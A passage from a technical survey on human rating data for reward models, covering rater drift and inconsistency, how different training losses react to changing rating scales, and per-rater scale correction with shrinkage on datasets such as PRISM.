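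Annotator 1's standard may also have shifted later, despite the earlier flat rate. In a later session with sentences from other papers, Annotator 1 found 17.9% of the 2026 sentences annoying, while Annotator 2's rate fell to 5.0%. Annotator 1 also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. These changes make the absolute rates unreliable. The main finding, that 2026 sentences are annoying more often than 2019 sentences, is more reliable because each batch mixed sentences from both years in random order.

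### Re-scoring after four months

Gailit and colleagues asked the three annotators of their Estonian texts to score 250 of the texts again after four months, and two did. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, at 0.58 and 0.42. The two annotators' new scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68.

The choice of texts offers a simpler explanation for this than the two scales having moved closer together. Gailit and colleagues picked 220 of the 250 texts because one annotator's score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Such texts are especially likely to have received an accidental or careless score, and a second score would usually be less extreme. The same two annotators' scores had originally correlated at 0.63 on the full set of 1,000 texts, so the 0.68 may be little more than a return to their usual level.

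A correlation is also a poor measure of drift. If an annotator had added 20 points to every score, the old and new scores would correlate perfectly. Detecting drift requires measuring the average change in scores, preferably on texts chosen at random. The 30 texts that Gailit and colleagues added as a control come closer to this, and most of their scores changed by no more than 25 points. Both annotators recognised some texts but said they did not remember the scores they had given.

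### Inconsistent ratings in feedback data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a request to a chatbot is. Among pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms.

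Some of these pairs were not equivalent, so a difference in their ratings could be justified. The clearest cases of inconsistency are 44 from PRISM in which a person rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. The ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the rater had no real opinion about a routine greeting. The other answers may also have affected the rating, because PRISM's raters score several models' answers to a prompt.

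Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the sample doesn't show how often people contradict themselves. It also doesn't show whether ratings tended to rise or fall over time. Measuring drift would require all the identical repeats, including the consistent ones, in the order people rated them.

Inconsistency may still bias the results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is associated with more permissive judgments, but they leave open whether removing highly inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Part of the 13-point gap could come from the limits of the scale, since a careless rating of a request that deserves a 95 can be far too low but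 only slightly too high.

### Auditing the state of raters

Working conditions might also change people's judgments over time. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to audit feedback data for this. They use *rater state* to mean a person's current emotions, attention and self-control. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort over those that move on to practical help.

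This would be a change in preferences, so it could affect comparisons as well as scores. Suppose raters normally choose a comforting answer over a practical one 50% of the time, but strained raters choose it 65% of the time. If strained raters provide a fifth of the labels, the overall share rises to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the comforting answer then gains a reward advantage of 0.12. The final stage of training can magnify it, multiplying the odds of the comforting answer by

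e^(0.12 / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured how large the effect is in practice.

Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material may also shift together. Checks that look for disagreement between raters would then miss the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure, though not larger.

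Datasets rarely record raters' emotional states, so an auditor has to rely on indirect signs. Timestamps can show how long a session has lasted, and the prompts can show how much sensitive material a rater has recently seen. The auditor would look for preferences that change during a session, after a run of distressing prompts, or for many raters at once. If these changes disappeared after accounting for the topic, the model version and any new rating instructions, emotional state would be a less likely explanation.

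Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet applied the audit to any rater data. Their planned pilot would examine the answers that three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an openly available language model, give to 200 prompts. It would test whether their automatic measures of comforting language are reliable and distinguish between topics and training stages. The pilot can't test whether strain changes human judgments, and GPT-4o, not people, judged the new comparisons used to train that model. Their most direct prediction is that raters' preference for comforting answers grows as they see more distressing content. Testing this would require companies' records of individual raters, or experiments that deliberately put raters under stress, which would need ethical review.

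## What changing scales do to different training losses

If nobody notices that a rater's scale has grown or moved, the developer trains the reward model on uncorrected grades. The harm depends on the *training loss*, the formula that training minimizes, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the ratings. Some losses treat the grades as quantities and others use only their order, so a change of scale that distorts one reward model may leave another unaffected.

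### Regression on the scores

The simplest loss takes the rating itself as the number to predict. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used it to train reward models on simulated ratings from 1 to 10:

loss = average of (rating − predicted total reward)²

If the predicted total is 2.6 for a clip rated 2, the clip adds a squared error of 0.36 to the average. Chatbot developers can use the same approach. *HelpSteer2* (2024) trains a reward model to predict scores from 0 to 4 for an answer's helpfulness and four other qualities.

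Extending the scale doesn't change the existing targets for this loss. If a rater who has been using 0 to 4 gives a very bad clip a −1, every earlier 2 still has a target of 2. *HelpSteer2* also points out that under regression a 4 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another, which need not be true of rewards from the Bradley-Terry model. That comparison holds only while a 4 keeps the same meaning.

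The numbers that raters pick for their classes can greatly affect what a robot learns. Suppose two raters sort clips of a hopping robot into the same five classes, but one numbers them 0 to 4 and the other −4 to 0. Each clip shows 50 steps, and an attempt lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot falls. Both raters put passable hopping in the middle class. On the scale from 0 to 4, it earns 2 points per 50 steps, or 40 in a full attempt, while an immediate fall earns 0. On the scale from −4 to 0, passable hopping loses 40 points in a full attempt and an immediate fall loses only 4, so training would teach the robot to fall over. If every attempt had the same length, the choice of scale would make no difference.

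Converting each rater's grades to a range from 0 to 1 removes this problem. The usual formula, *min-max normalisation*, is

normalised rating = (rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

Both raters' middle classes now become 0.5, but adding a −1 still raises the converted grades of earlier clips, as it did on the scale from 0 to 2. On a scale from 0 to 4, a 2 becomes (2 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.5 before the −1 is added and (2 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6 afterward.

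For a single rater, this does no harm if the developer normalises once, after all the ratings are in, because the formula then stretches and shifts the whole scale evenly. But if rating and training alternate, a 2 from before the extension has a target of 0.5 and a 2 from afterwards has 0.6, unless the developer recalculates the old targets. The difference is half a class on the new scale, although the rater meant the same thing both times. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) avoids the problem by always using 1 and 5 as the lowest and highest ratings, whatever grades people gave, which works only because its raters could not go beyond 1 and 5.

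Other conversions can be more fragile. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, use the target

log(1 + α × sum of the rating over all steps of the clip)

With their α of 0.5 and a clip of 50 steps, grades of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 3.3, 3.9, 4.3 and 4.6. If the rater had numbered the same classes 1 to 5, the gap between the two worst classes would shrink from 3.3 to 0.7. A grade of −1 would have no target, because the formula would require the logarithm of −24. The developer would have to renumber the classes first, and each choice of numbers would give different gaps.

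### Boundaries between classes

White and colleagues' loss doesn't use the grades as quantities. It first rescales the predicted totals so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. If R is a clip's rescaled total, and class i runs from boundary Bᵢ to boundary Bᵢ₊₁, then

probability of class i = e^(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / (sum of the same expression over all classes)

The exponent is positive when R lies between the two boundaries and negative when it lies outside them. A larger k concentrates more of the probability on the most likely class. The loss for a clip is the negative log probability of the class the rater chose.

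White and colleagues set the boundaries using the number of clips in each class. Suppose a rater has given two 0s, three 1s and one 2, and the model's rescaled totals for the six clips, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The lowest two totals go in class 0, the next three in class 1 and the highest in class 2, regardless of how the rater rated those particular clips. Each boundary is then halfway between neighbouring totals from different classes, here at 0.3 and 0.8.

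The rater's numbers appear nowhere in this calculation. Calling the classes −7, 3 and 100 would give the same boundaries and the same loss.

Extending the scale also keeps the classes in the same order, but it can change how strongly the loss separates them. Suppose the rater gives a dreadful clip a −1, and the model predicts a total for it as far below the old minimum as the old maximum was above it. Rescaling compresses the six earlier totals into the range from 0.5 to 1, and the boundaries are now at 0.25, 0.65 and 0.9. The clip that had a total of 0.5 and a rating of 1 now has a total of 0.75. It is still in class 1 with the same neighbours, but with k = 30, the predicted probability of its class falls from 99% to 74%.

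The developer could compensate with a larger k, but a value that suits the scale before an extension may not suit it afterwards. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) explores several ways to optimise the method.

An extension also changes how the loss treats clips already rated 0. White and colleagues write that a class is most probable when the total is halfway between its boundaries. This is roughly true of their formula for classes in the middle of the scale, but the probability of the bottom class keeps rising as the total falls to 0. As long as 0 is the lowest grade, training pushes clips rated 0 toward the bottom of the range. Once the scale includes −1, training pushes them toward the middle of their class instead. This is reasonable if the rater now considers these clips bad but not the worst.

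For a clip rated 3, the loss penalizes predicting class 1 more than predicting class 4, because the formula uses the boundaries between classes. Wu and colleagues object that the loss treats the classes as unrelated, so that class 1 is no worse a prediction than class 4. That is true of many classification losses, but not of this one. With five classes of equal width and a k of 30, the formula gives class 3 a probability of 23% if the clip's total falls in the middle of class 4, but only 0.5% if it falls in the middle of class 1, which makes the loss much larger.

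Uneven classes are a more serious weakness. According to *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), bad ratings dominate early in training, and some training batches contain only one class. If every clip in a batch is rated 0, class 0 takes up the whole range and the batch gives no information about where class 1 begins. The reward model then tends to predict the most common class for everything. The paper's remedy is to include every class in each batch and give rare classes more weight in the loss. Its raters were AI models, but White and colleagues note the same weakness for human ratings.

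Another loss copes better with extension. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use the *ordered logit* model, in which cut-points on the reward scale separate the classes and need not be evenly spaced. For classes 0, 1 and 2 with cut-points at 3 and 7,

probability of class 0 = F(3 − R)
probability of class 1 = F(7 − R) − F(3 − R)
probability of class 2 = 1 − F(7 − R)

R is now the clip's total reward without rescaling, and F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). A clip with a reward of 4 has probabilities of 27%, 68% and 5%. Adding a class −1 with a cut-point at 1 splits class 0's 27% into 5% for −1 and 22% for 0, and leaves the other two probabilities unchanged. A developer who recorded when the rater added the class could treat the earlier 0s as "0 or −1" and keep using 27% for them.

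### Ranking one clip from each class

Kharyal and colleagues designed their loss partly so that the number of classes can change during training. It works as follows:

1. Draw one clip at random from each rating class.
2. Use the reward model to predict each clip's total reward.
3. Rank the clips by predicted total, starting with 0 for the lowest.
4. Subtract each clip's rating from its rank, square the differences and average them.
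5. Adjust the reward model to reduce this average.

With n classes, the formula is

loss = (1/n) × sum of (rank − rating)²

Suppose the model predicts totals of 12, 9 and 20 for clips rated 0, 1 and 2. Their ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. If the model instead predicted 9, 12 and 20, the loss would be 0.

Ordinary ranks are hard to train on because a small change in a predicted total usually leaves every rank the same, which gives no information about which way to adjust the model. Kharyal and colleagues therefore use *soft ranks*, from *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (2020), which change gradually as the totals do. A setting called the regularisation strength determines how gradually. At a strength of 1, two clips whose totals differ by 0.4 get soft ranks of 0.3 and 0.7. If the clips are in the right order, the loss is 0.09, and training can reduce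 it by moving their totals further apart. Once the totals differ by 1 or more, the soft ranks are exactly 0 and 1 and the loss is 0.

The formula assumes the classes are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. If a rater extends a 0-to-4 scale down to −1, the developer can renumber the six classes from 0 to 5. An old 2 becomes a 3, and its correct rank also rises by one because each draw now includes a clip from the new bottom class. The reward model can keep the old clips in the same order.

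Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimises this loss if and only if it gives every clip in a higher class a larger total than every clip in a lower class. This is because the loss is zero only when every clip's rank equals its rating, which happens only when the clips are in the right order. They call the set of solutions *complete* because it includes every reward function that agrees with the ratings, and *minimal* because it includes no others.

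The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- A fixed reward function determines how good the rater finds each clip.
- The classes divide the range of that function into intervals that don't overlap.
- The reward model is flexible enough to represent the function.
- The soft ranks equal the true ranks.

A second theorem relaxes the last assumption. It allows each soft rank to be wrong by up to ε, provided that

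ε < (√(2n) − 2) / (n − 2)

In this version, any loss of at most ε² counts as a solution. The smallest ordering mistake, swapping two neighbouring clips, gives a loss of at least 2(1 − ε)²/n, which the bound on ε keeps above ε². The bound falls from 0.41 for 4 classes to 0.29 for 12, the fewest and most that participants in the user study used, so the ranking has to be somewhat more precise as raters add classes.

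The boundary loss has no such guarantee. Kharyal and colleagues show that it can reject even the rater's true reward function, because it pulls the clips' predicted rewards toward particular points within their rating classes, and the true rewards may lie elsewhere.

But the guarantee covers only the order of the clips. Totals of 1, 2 and 3 for three classes satisfy the theorem, and so do 1, 2 and 10, although the two sets can lead to different behaviour, as with the ordinal labels earlier. If all clips have the same length, the loss doesn't fix the zero point either, so the learned reward function could make the hopping robot prefer an early fall. In practice, the sizes of the rewards depend on other parts of the training, such as the penalty that Kharyal and colleagues add to discourage large rewards.

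### How a changed standard reverses the order

The table compares the effects of different scale changes. It assumes that the developer renumbers the classes from 0 before applying the ranking loss.

| Change | Regression on raw scores | Regression on min-max scores | Class boundaries | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every grade | Every total rises by 1 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
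| Multiply every grade by 10 | Rewards grow tenfold | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Relabel the top grade from 4 to 10 | Gaps change | Gaps change | No effect | No effect |
| Add −1 while old classes keep their meaning | Old targets stay the same | Old targets rise | Same order, but classes may narrow | Same order, with one more clip per draw |
| Move the cut-points | Old and new grades conflict | Old and new grades conflict | Old and new grades conflict | Old and new grades conflict |

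None of the losses is immune to recalibration, the change in the last row. For the ranking loss, Kharyal and colleagues' analysis of noisy ratings shows what goes wrong. If a clip's rating varies at random, the expected loss for that clip is

(rank − average rating)² + variance of the rating

The reward model can't affect the variance, so training moves the clip's rank toward the average rating it would receive. The loss therefore recovers the right order if better behaviour gets higher ratings *on average*.

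Random slips usually meet this condition. Suppose a good clip gets a 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and a worse clip gets a 0, 1 or 2 with the same probabilities. The worse clip gets the higher rating 9% of the time, but the good clip still has the higher average, 2 compared with 1. The analysis ignores that the loss draws clips by their assigned class, so a mislabelled clip is also drawn from the wrong class.

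Recalibration can break the condition. Suppose a rater spreads a scale from 0 to 4 evenly over the qualities seen so far, as the range principle predicts, and rounds to the nearest grade. After the rater has seen qualities from 0 to 50, each grade covers 12.5 points, and a clip of quality 40 gets 40 / 12.5 = 3.2, or a 3. Then the robot improves, and the rater sees a clip of quality 100. Each grade now covers 25 points, and a clip of quality 60 gets 60 / 25 = 2.4, or a 2.

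The ranking loss will now train the reward model to put the clip of quality 40 above the clip of quality 60 and any other later clip with a quality between 40 and 62.5, since all of these get a 2. Collecting more ratings wouldn't fix this. Later clips of quality 40 would also get a 2, so the average rating for that quality would stay above 2 as long as the dataset included any of the earlier 3s.

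If the rater had instead kept the old unit of 12.5 and extended the scale, the clip of quality 60 would get a 5 (60 / 12.5 = 4.8, rounded) and the clip of quality 100 would get an 8. The earlier 3 would still be correct, and both the ranking loss and regression on the raw scores would produce the right order. In this example, whether the rater extends or stretches the scale matters more than the choice of loss.

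### The weight of a class with one clip

Under the ranking loss, extending the scale often gives one clip disproportionate weight, because a new class often starts with a single clip. Suppose a rater has given one −1, thirty-nine 0s and sixty 1s. Every draw contains one clip from each class. Kharyal and colleagues make 64 draws for each update of the reward model, so the clip rated −1 appears 64 times, while each clip rated 1 appears about once. The −1 accounts for a third of the terms in this loss, compared with one of the 100 terms under plain regression.

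This is useful if the clip really is the worst, because the reward model can't reach a low loss by fitting the many ordinary clips while getting a rare disaster wrong. But if the rater pressed the wrong key, a third of the loss is computed from a mistaken rating. The averaging in the noise analysis does little to reduce this error, because the rater rated the clip only once and no other clips are in its class.

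The weighting that corrects the boundary loss for uneven classes carries the same risk. A developer could ask raters to confirm the first few clips in any new class, or cap the weight of any single clip. The ranking loss could also draw from a new class less often until it has more clips, since the method doesn't need every class in every draw.

### Robots trained with each loss

Kharyal and colleagues trained robots with the ranking loss and with the boundary loss, using 100 ratings from each person in their user study. The table shows the robots' final scores under the built-in reward function, where higher is better.

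| Robot | Ranking loss | Boundary loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.65 | −44.62 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

The ranking loss did clearly better with both robots. The Reacher result is still poor, because the rated clips, each showing a complete attempt, had an average score of −13.27. The raters may have wanted something that the built-in reward doesn't measure, or 100 ratings may have been too few.

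It's also unclear why the ranking loss did better. The raters filled their classes unevenly, which causes problems for the boundary loss even if nobody extends or recalibrates a scale. The ranking loss also did better when a program supplied the ratings on a fixed scale with equally full classes, scoring −19.91 on Reacher against −39.13 for the boundary loss. So some of its advantage must come from something other than changing scales.

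Sensitivity to the number of classes may be part of the explanation. In simulations with Reacher, the ranking loss gave similar results for different numbers of classes, while the boundary loss did not. In White and colleagues' experiments, no single number of classes was best for the boundary loss. More classes improved results for a simulated walking robot but worsened them for a four-legged one. When one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot on scales with 2 to 8 classes, the scales with 3 to 7 worked better than those with 2 or 8, but this comparison used only one rater and three runs per scale.

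The ranking loss also tolerated far more label noise than the boundary loss. Kharyal and colleagues moved a random share of clips up or down by one class in a task where a robot balances a double pendulum. With 80% of the clips moved, the ranking loss did about as well as the boundary loss with 10% moved. But errors that are equally likely in both directions average out, so this test is weak evidence of how the ranking loss would handle a rater who grows stricter and therefore errs in one direction.

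### Changing classes during training

Kharyal and colleagues also compared the losses in experiments that used simulated ratings during training. In most tasks, the program merged some classes after the first 40 ratings. For the humanoid robot, the published settings list only one set of thresholds, with no later merging. The boundary loss used its own standard settings.

| Task | Classes merged later? | Ranking loss | Boundary loss |
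|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | Yes | 737 | 77 |
| Walker, standing | Yes | 594 | 239 |
| Cheetah, running | Yes | 748 | 111 |
| Quadruped, walking | Yes | 501 | 438 |
| Quadruped, running | Yes | 451 | 467 |
| Humanoid, standing | No | 537 | 5 |

The results don't suggest that the ranking loss's advantage came from changing the classes. Its advantage was very large for the humanoid, where no classes were merged, but there was no statistically significant advantage in final score for the quadruped, where classes were merged. This is only weak evidence because the tasks differ in many other ways.

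A direct test would run the ranking loss twice on the same task, once with changing classes and once with fixed ones. Kharyal and colleagues did not test the changing classes on their own. They did test two other features of their method, collecting more ratings early in training and choosing clips partly by their predicted reward. Removing both made little difference in two of three tasks.

In the experiments, the reward model that ordered clips more accurately did not always train the better agent. For the running cheetah, a reward model trained on comparisons with a method called PEBBLE matched the built-in reward's order of the clips more closely than one trained with the ranking loss (0.88 compared with 0.60, where 1 means identical order). Yet the cheetah trained with the ranking loss scored 748, and the one trained with PEBBLE only 464. The difference may be due to the sizes of the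 rewards or to how each method chose its clips.

A program rated the clips in these online experiments and never became stricter as the robot improved, so the conflict between the clips of quality 40 and 60 could not arise. Measuring how often it arises with human raters would require them to rate clips throughout training. The user study can't be used to measure this, because its clips came in random order and it had no fixed-scale group. A better study would have the same people rate a learning robot on a fixed scale and an extendable one, with the order of the scales randomized and different clips for each, and then train reward models on each set of ratings.

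Simulations could narrow the question first. Metz and colleagues' software divides the range of rewards into ten equal grades and can update the divisions as new behaviour arrives. A simulated rater that updates the divisions would act much like a person who stretches a fixed scale over a wider range. A second simulated rater could keep the old divisions and add grades at the end. Comparing the two under each loss would show how much recalibration a robot's training can withstand.

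## Estimating each rater's scale

A developer who knew each rater's response function could correct for differences in how raters use the scale before pooling their grades. In practice, the developer has to estimate these functions from the grades, which also depend on what each rater saw and what they value.

### Rescaling each rater's grades

The simplest corrections convert each rater's grades separately. Min-max normalisation stretches them to run from 0 to 1. A *z-score* is the grade minus the rater's average, divided by the standard deviation of the rater's grades. A *percentile rank* depends only on how the rater's grades are ordered:

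percentile rank = share of the rater's items with a lower grade + half the share with the same grade

In *ReasonEdit*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used percentile ranks to train a reward model. Five trained raters scored 113,898 AI-written critiques of edited images from 1 to 5 for logic, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers dropped one rater whose scores were mostly high and barely varied. They averaged the other four raters' percentile ranks for each critique and converted the average to a point on a bell curve, so that 0.5 became 0 and 0.84 became 1. They then trained the reward model to predict these values.

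Chen and colleagues rejected z-scores because the raw scores did not follow a bell curve. Calculating z-scores doesn't require a bell curve, but a z-score only shifts and stretches a scale, so it can't align the grades of two raters whose distributions have different shapes. Even so, percentile ranks did only slightly better than raw scores or z-scores in tests that left out one rater at a time.

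Percentile ranks suit self-chosen scales because the numbers raters pick for their classes don't matter. The ranks also change little when a rater extends the scale. Suppose a rater has given forty 0s, forty 1s and twenty 2s, and then gives one very bad clip a −1. The table shows the converted grades before and after the −1.

| Grade | Min-max | z-score | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0.33 | −1.07 → −1.02 | 0.20 → 0.21 |
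| 1 | 0.50 → 0.67 | 0.27 → 0.28 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 → 1 | 1.60 → 1.59 | 0.90 → 0.90 |

Only the min-max values move much, because they depend entirely on the two most extreme grades.

But percentile ranks, like corrections based on geometric means, put raters on the same scale only if the raters saw comparable items. Suppose two raters with identical standards each grade ten clips. The first sees mostly falls and gives six 0s, three 1s and one 2. The second sees mostly good hops and gives one 0, three 1s and six 2s. A grade of 1 becomes 0.75 for the first rater and 0.25 for the second, although both mean the same thing by it. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem because every rater scored every critique.

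The raters must also agree on how good the items are overall. If two people check the same 100 answers for harm, and one finds 10 harmful while the other finds 50, their percentile ranks will both average 0.5. The ranks preserve each person's view of which answers are worse, but both percentile ranks and z-scores remove the disagreement about how much harm there is.

Another problem is that reviewers often score too few papers for anyone to estimate their scales, as Wang and Shah (2018) note in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. A reviewer with three low scores may be harsh, or may have received three weak papers. The paper also cites the experience of John Langford, programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who reported that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful".

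### Shrinking toward the average rater

*Shrinkage* deals with small samples by pulling each rater's estimate toward the average of all raters, more strongly for raters with little data. Raj applied it to reward models in a method called PEBS and tested the method mainly on PRISM.

Differences in how raters use the scale are hard to correct for in PRISM, because participants wrote their own prompts and so rarely rated the same answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots about subjects they chose themselves. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it, to avoid anchoring. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are less comparable between people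 than rankings are.

PEBS fits the straight-line response function to each rater, with the model's reward standing in for quality. It estimates the lines in four steps:

1. Train a single reward model on everyone's comparisons.
2. For each rater, find the slope and offset that best predict the rater's scores from the model's rewards.
3. Estimate how much raters' true slopes vary. This is the variance of the fitted slopes minus the part that sampling error would produce.
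4. Pull each fitted slope toward the average slope, then do the same for the offsets.

The last step uses

weight = t / (t + V)

shrunk slope = weight × own slope + (1 − weight) × average slope

Here t is the variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of one rater's estimate. Suppose two raters both have a fitted slope of 10, and the average slope is 5. The first has given many ratings, so V is a quarter of t and the weight is 0.8. The shrunk slope is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The second has given few ratings, so V is three times t and the weight is 0.25. The shrunk slope is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25. If everything else is the same, the first rater has given 12 times as many ratings as the second, such as 72 and 6.

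V depends on how much the rewards vary across the answers a person rated, as well as on the number of ratings. If the reward model gives all those answers nearly the same reward, many different slopes fit the scores about equally well, so V is large and the weight is small.

Raj estimates that in PRISM, raters' offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points, while the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of about 23.5. The weight on a rater's own data therefore rises to about 0.5 after five ratings and 0.8 after twenty.

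### What shrinkage gained

Raj fitted the lines to part of each person's PRISM scores and used them to predict the rest. The error is the root mean squared error for 1,394 raters, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Method | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving each rater their own line, and shrinkage adds 0.4 points. Within each line, the offset accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Correcting only the offset, with shrinkage, reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slope reduced it by 0.74%. Correcting the offset helped even when Raj shuffled the model's rewards, so the benefit mostly reflects knowing which raters tend to give high scores. On PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, correcting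 the offset or the slope alone made predictions worse, but correcting both reduced the error by 9.66%.

Shrinkage matters more when data are scarce. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to match the single line. Shrunk lines did better than the single line from five ratings on, but worse at around three. With the correct weights, shrinkage should do no worse on average, so the weights are probably unreliable when a rater has given so few ratings. Raj recommends using the single line until a person has given five ratings.

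The gain fell only slightly, to 7.55%, when the method learned from the first 80% of answers and predicted the last 20%. This suggests that the lines stayed fairly stable, but PRISM's survey and conversations together took people only 70 minutes on average, so the result is weak evidence about whether scales drift over days or weeks.

When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell further, to 5.88%. Part of the original 8.58% may therefore have come from learning about a particular conversation rather than the person. P-GenRM, a rival method that groups people by learned types, reduced the error by 8.13% in this stricter test.

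Predictions got worse for 28.1% of raters. Some of these cases must be due to chance, because the test scores are noisy, but shrinkage also systematically misrepresents people who really are unusual and have given few ratings. Raj warns that these people may disproportionately come from underrepresented groups and recommends checking how the correction affects them.

The method also failed with some reward models. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated its five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. Among reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the coherence error by 42% for one based on Phi-3, but increased it by 171% for one based on Llama-3-8B and by 110% for one based on Yi-1.5-34B. The last two models gave nearly the same prediction for every answer, although Raj doesn't claim that this caused the failure. These results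 are a reason to check any new reward model before relying on the correction, even though the test involved no differences between people and PEBS worked with a smaller Llama model on both PRISM and PluriHarms.

### Why ranking accuracy cannot change

A correction like this can't improve how often the reward model picks the answer a rater prefers, because any line with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order. For example, if the model gives two answers rewards of 1 and 2, the predicted scores for a rater with an offset of 40 and a slope of 9 are 49 and 58. With a slope of 6.25, they are 46.25 and 52.5. On PRISM, the model picked the preferred answer 68.34% of the time with both the single line and the shrunk lines. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative shrunk slope, which reverses the order, but this did not change the overall figure.

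The correction can change the sizes of the gaps, which some training methods use. The average Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but the loss on a typical pair hardly changed. Raj links the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. This is puzzling because a rater's offset cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula.

Gap sizes also matter in reinforcement learning that combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In one of Raj's tests, training on the uncorrected reward broke down once the chatbot had moved far enough from the starting model, while training on the corrected reward did not. But multiplying the reward by a slope also changes the relative strength of the penalty, so adjusting the penalty directly might have worked just as well.

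Raj also used corrected rewards to relabel the preference pairs and then trained new chatbots on them. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. But the same person rated both answers in a pair, so a correction with a positive slope would keep their order and label the pair as the uncorrected reward model does. If relabeling uses only that order, the gain must come from replacing people's noisy choices with the reward model's predictions, not from correcting their scales.

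Converting scores to rewards can change the order of two answers when different people rated them. Suppose a generous rater gives answer X a 70 and a severe rater gives answer Y a 60. If their offsets are 50 and 30 and both have a slope of 10, the scores convert to rewards of 2 for X and 3 for Y, which puts Y ahead. A reward model trained on the converted scores could learn a different ranking from one trained on the raw scores.

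### Correcting a scale or erasing a disagreement

Moving Y ahead of X is right only if the raters' offsets and slopes reflect how they use the slider, but they may instead reflect what the raters want. Raj presents them as differences in calibration, separate from disagreement about content, but also says that differences in values account for most of the variation in slope on PRISM. If so, correcting for scale largely means correcting for differences in values.

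The evidence for that attribution is incomplete. Raj reports that the variation attributed to values is 15.6 times as large as the variation from rating noise. A high ratio suggests that the differences in slope are real, but comparing them with noise can't show whether they come from values or from habits of using the slider.

The harm from a mistake depends on what the developer uses the line for. Suppose the reward model has learned that most people like long answers, but one rater doesn't care about length. That rater's slope will be low, perhaps 2 when the average is 10. Using this slope to predict the rater's scores does no harm, because the predictions will reflect the rater's indifference to length.

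Converting the rater's scores to a common scale is riskier, because it reverses the line:

common score = (score − offset) / slope

If this rater scores an accurate answer 10 points above an inaccurate one, the converted gap is 5 units, compared with 1 unit for an average rater. This conversion would be appropriate if the first rater were using only a small part of the slider. But if the low slope reflects indifference to length, the conversion wrongly makes this rater's view of accuracy count five times as much as an average rater's.

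Shrinkage can also reverse the sign of a rater's slope. A rater who dislikes what the reward model favours may have a slope of −5. If the average slope is 5 and the rater's own slope has a weight of 0.25, the shrunk slope is 0.25 × (−5) + 0.75 × 5 = 2.5, so the method predicts that this person prefers the answers they dislike. More ratings from this person would eventually correct the prediction.

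Some of the differences in PRISM's ratings are clearly about content. Fourteen people, half of them religious, asked chatbots some version of whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when the question was the same. Demographic groups don't provide an easy way to tell differences in values from differences in scale use. Raj compared the fitted slopes and offsets with six characteristics, including age, region and political orientation. The only reliable link was between gender and the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

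A later experiment suggests that pooling people's preferences may lose less than these differences imply. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. People preferred a model trained on everyone's PRISM preferences to a generic one, and adding a component trained on the person's own preferences helped only marginally. This doesn't show that people share the same values, because the model had limited data on each person and some people may have changed their minds in two years. The model also learned from comparisons, so the experiment did not test a correction for scale.

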